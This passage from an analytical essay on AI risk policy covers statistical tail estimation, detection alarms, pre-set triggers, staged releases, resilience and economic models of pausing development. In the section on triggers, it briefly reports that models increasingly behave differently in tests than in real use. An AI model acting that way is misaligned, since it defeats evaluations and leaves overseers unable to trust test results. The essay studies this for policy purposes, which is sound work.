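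The reply is convincing about omission, but it depends on errors averaging zero. Underwriters who read the same frightening story may all overestimate the danger. Errors that look balanced can also distort the result. An estimate that is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low will be about five times too high on average. Keeping the writers and the underwriters separate, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend, should reduce the shared overestimation but not this second distortion. Their model also requires losses with a finite average, which a power law with an exponent of 1.0 does not have unless there is a maximum loss.

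Experts are probably not accurate enough to estimate the tail exponent this way. Suppose that, across all the scenarios, underwriters expect an event with more than 1,000 deaths every 20 years and one with more than 10,000 every 200 years. The larger events are a tenth as frequent, so the estimated exponent is 1.0. If the underwriters have overestimated the frequency of the larger events by a factor of three, the true exponent is about 1.5. An error of three is small compared with the factor of 50 between the two estimates for nuclear reactors.

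Dividing a disaster into steps can make estimates of its probability easier to check. An event tree starts from an initial failure and follows what could happen next, with a probability at each branch. For a cyberattack, the branches might be whether the model finds a flaw, whether the attacker gets in and whether the damage spreads to other companies. If a new model raises the chance of the first step from 5% to 20% and the other probabilities stay the same, the disaster becomes four times as likely. The analyst can update one branch from an evaluation and keep the others, so a new generation of AI makes an event tree less outdated than a record of past harms.

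Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method's first large-scale use to the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That study was apparently also the source of the estimate of one in 20,000 reactor-years. They warn that such methods assume engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for general-purpose AI than for a reactor. After a workshop with 22 experts, they found no agreement on the best way to model AI risk, and they list validating such models as an open problem.

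### From failure to harm

All of these methods need some account of how a failure turns into harm. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses a simple mathematical model to show how much this account matters. In the model, some measurable property of an AI system, such as its computing resources, varies at random. There is no harm while the property stays below a threshold. When it crosses the threshold, the system jumps to a new state, and the harm depends on how far the property exceeds the threshold.

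If the distance past the threshold follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5 and harm grows in proportion to that distance, harm also has an exponent of 1.5. If harm instead grows as the distance to the power of 1.5, so that going ten times as far past the threshold does about 32 times as much harm, its exponent falls to 1.0. Measurements of the system would be identical in both cases. Perrier assumes the relationship between the system and the harm without testing it against data, and which property to measure is also an open question.

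Researchers can test parts of that relationship on a small scale. In chaos testing, they corrupt one agent's output to see whether the error spreads to the others. In one experiment that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites, two agents received the same scam message and both correctly judged it fake, but each then relied on the other's agreement instead of checking. Agents that confirm each other's judgments this way could also spread a mistake. The report's guess is that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

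The reactions of people and institutions are harder to test. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money, including about $56 billion for deaths and destroyed property. Much of the rest came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour. Insurers also stopped covering terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects until the government intervened. An AI disaster could cause similar reactions, and no evaluation of the model would show how far they would spread.

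## How can decisions be made when detection would come too late?

Regulators and developers can act before a statistical test is conclusive, and they usually should if the measures are reversible and impose little burden. More burdensome measures are harder to justify. Slowing development can reduce the danger if researchers use the extra time to make later systems safer, but pausing only to watch for harm would mostly prolong exposure to the danger.

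### The cost of waiting

If the tail exponent has fallen from 1.5 to 1.0, the 49 disasters needed for a reliable alarm would together kill about 88,000 people on average, compared with about 15,000 if the exponent had stayed at 1.5. Waiting for the alarm would therefore mean about 73,000 more deaths, whether the disasters take one year or fifty.

A less reliable alarm comes sooner. In Lorden's formula, accepting a false alarm every 10 events instead of every 100 halves the number of events needed, because the logarithm of 10 is half the logarithm of 100. The exact averages fall even faster:

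| Average events between false alarms | Events needed, formula | Events needed, exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 5 |
| 100 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 37 |

The loosest of these alarms could sound within a generation that causes only five events. In such a generation, it sounds about 70% of the time if the tail has changed and about 40% of the time if it hasn't, so an alarm less than doubles the odds that the new generation is more dangerous.

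Whether that is good enough depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, K the extra harm from each event that occurs between the change and the alarm, and p the chance that the change begins at any given event. The average cost per event is then roughly

F/γ + p × K × ln(γ)/D

where γ is again the average number of events between false alarms and D the information per event. The cost is lowest when

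γ = D × F / (p × K)

In the example, each event after the change kills about 1,500 more people than before. Suppose one generation in ten brings such a change and each generation causes five events, so p is 1 in 50. It is then best to accept one false alarm every 100 events if each false alarm does as much harm as about 32,000 deaths, or one every 10 events if each does as much harm as 3,200 deaths.

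A few weeks of extra audits would do far less harm than that, so a regulator could order them on very weak evidence. Withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on might do much more harm. The calculation also assumes that the response restores the old tail. If it prevents only a tenth of the extra deaths, K is a tenth as large and the alarm should be ten times as strict. People may also start to ignore an alarm that is often wrong, and the formula leaves this out.

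### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and major laws take years to write. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work. For example, some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers.

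Governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a warning from the first edition of the international report that a sudden leap in capabilities could even make it impossible to limit the damage.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure. A good record can also precede a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 explosion, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

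Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register their models, commission independent risk assessments and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but consider it a reason to pass process rules now, because these produce evidence at low cost.

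That argument is convincing for gaps developers could fill, such as late incident reports and missing data on use. But better reporting cannot provide data on large-harm events that have not happened, so the tail exponent would remain unknown.

Their critics disagree with them less than the debate suggests. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whose 2024 article is one of the main targets, ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, and they also support incident reporting. The main dispute is over costly restrictions. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants regulators to show first that AI adds risks beyond those of existing computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because no past data exist to calibrate them. They are right about the data, but the lack of data makes low estimates as unreliable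 as high ones.

Casper and colleagues reply that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests also called for more evidence in order to delay regulation, and that five of the seventeen authors did not disclose their industry affiliations. These points are reasons to examine the argument closely, but they don't show that it is wrong.

### Triggers fixed in advance

One way to act on weaker evidence is to decide beforehand how to respond to each possible finding. Several developers did something similar in 2025, adding safeguards before release when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks that year describing how they would manage such risks.

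Setting a trigger early makes it harder to change later, when acting on it would delay a profitable product. It also keeps analysts from choosing their test after seeing the record. The calculation above supports using several triggers rather than one. A worrying test result might lead to audits, and a serious near miss might lead to limits on what the model can access. Withdrawing the model might require much stronger evidence.

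The main objection is that nobody knows where to set the triggers. Developers following the European Union's code of practice are supposed to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but the code doesn't define this, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Models also increasingly behave differently in tests than in real use, so a dangerous one might never set off a trigger. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well companies' risk management works in practice.

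### Slower and staged releases

A developer can also release a model to a few users first and expand access as evidence comes in. This works well for catching frequent failures. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicted sepsis accurately in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A trial in a few hospitals could have revealed such a common failure quickly.

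A staged release works much less well for disasters. If a tenth as many people use a model, the test for a change in risk takes about ten times as long, and the expected death toll during the test is the same. A staged release lowers that toll only if it also limits how large each disaster can become, or if people use the extra time for work that doesn't depend on disasters, such as testing the model and fixing the flaws it finds in other software.

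*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for expanding the use of a technology gradually. In the model, a company learns about a technology by using it more widely and by waiting, but it cannot reverse an expansion. The company is more willing to take risks than society because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result. In each period, the regulator caps the company's expansion at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, and it adjusts future caps as it learns more. The company may know more than the regulator and decide to go slower. Since the company tolerates more risk than society, a danger serious enough to slow it down is also a good reason for society to want it slower. Under their assumptions, this is the only policy that both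 gives the best worst-case result and leaves the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

The theorem doesn't determine what the cap should be for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught us a lot. This reasoning is reasonable for common failures, but three years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk of one is low, as were Challenger's nine successful launches before the disaster.

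### Resilience

Vaccine stockpiles, offline backups and networks that operators can isolate all limit the damage after something goes wrong. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued early for building this kind of resilience, when many proposals focused on controlling what AI systems could do.

Resilience has an advantage when the tail exponent is unknown. If it halves the deaths in every disaster, it halves expected deaths whether the exponent is 1.5 or 1.0. The benefit of measures that stop only the very largest disasters is less certain because it depends on the exponent. Preventing any event from killing more than 100,000 people would lower the average toll per event from about 1,800 to 690 if the exponent is 1.0, but only from 300 to 290 if it is 1.5.

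Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that resilience measures work against harms from AI. Some could backfire, since attackers can also use tools that find software flaws for defenders. The benefits of resilience are also spread so widely that no single company or agency has much reason to fund it. The UK AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that pledge also covers other causes.

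The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favours resilience over restricting what companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

### Waiting until harm is clear

The case for holding back on regulation is that costly rules can block useful products and are hard to repeal. This case is strongest if AI spreads slowly through society, because governments would then have time to respond. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding overregulation for now while building up the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

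The proposal's weakness is deciding when the need is clear. The record of harms would show the need too late, so the proposal needs triggers based on other evidence, which again raises the problem of where to set them.

### When does a pause reduce risk?

According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed with specific proposals. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's figures in an economic model of when slowing down helps.

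The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project judges that at full speed this would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though the periods and definitions differ.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which the catastrophe occurs if it has not happened yet:

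hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

State hazard accrues for every month spent at a given level of capability. Step hazard accrues with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. Slowing down without adding to S therefore leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. A longer regime also gives more time to collect harm statistics, but every extra month adds exposure.

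For a pause after which development resumes on the same path, the hazard saved per month is initially

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in use. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's estimate for a strict safety regime. This makes m about 0.086. At the start, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month of pause saves 0.117. The value turns negative at month 15.9, when the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains ahead.

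An early pause is worthwhile even if safety research makes little progress. At the start, research has to remove only about 0.2% of later hazard per month to make up for the added exposure, but by month 15.9 it has to remove about 8% per month.

Harm statistics would reveal very little during a pause. At 0.75 large-harm events a year, the upper limit estimated earlier, a 12-month pause would add an average of 0.07 to the evidence that the exponent had fallen from 1.5 to 1.0, while a reliable alarm requires 4.61. Any argument for pausing to learn must therefore be based on safety research and testing.

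A pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime and the company later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points through this effect alone, but a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it. The result depends on step hazard rising no more than in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, catching up after a pause could increase the risk.

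#### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the combined hazard from three companies below about 0.05 a month and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. The 12-month limit reflects the time a rival would need to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the limit, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes 17.2 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and 12 of permitted delay, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

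If research is 69% as productive as assumed, one policy lets the company keep both promises. The company spends 12 months on safety research alone, then repeats the original 18-month path. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If research is as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of initial research is enough to keep both promises. Customers then lose 4.1% of that value, and the risk is also 8%.

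A pause sometimes reduces risk more if it comes later. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of early safety knowledge is lost along the way, the best time to start a 12-month pause is after about nine months. Waiting until then lowers the remaining risk only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the scenario's other numbers are also judgments. Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules, that the danger ends when the period does, and that outside assessors can measure the hazard. The last assumption is a serious problem for enforcement. Even companies exactly at the limit all year would have a 55% chance of causing no catastrophe, so a year without one could not show that they had stayed below the limit. A regulator would have to rely on the assessors' estimates, and there is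 no agreed method for making them.
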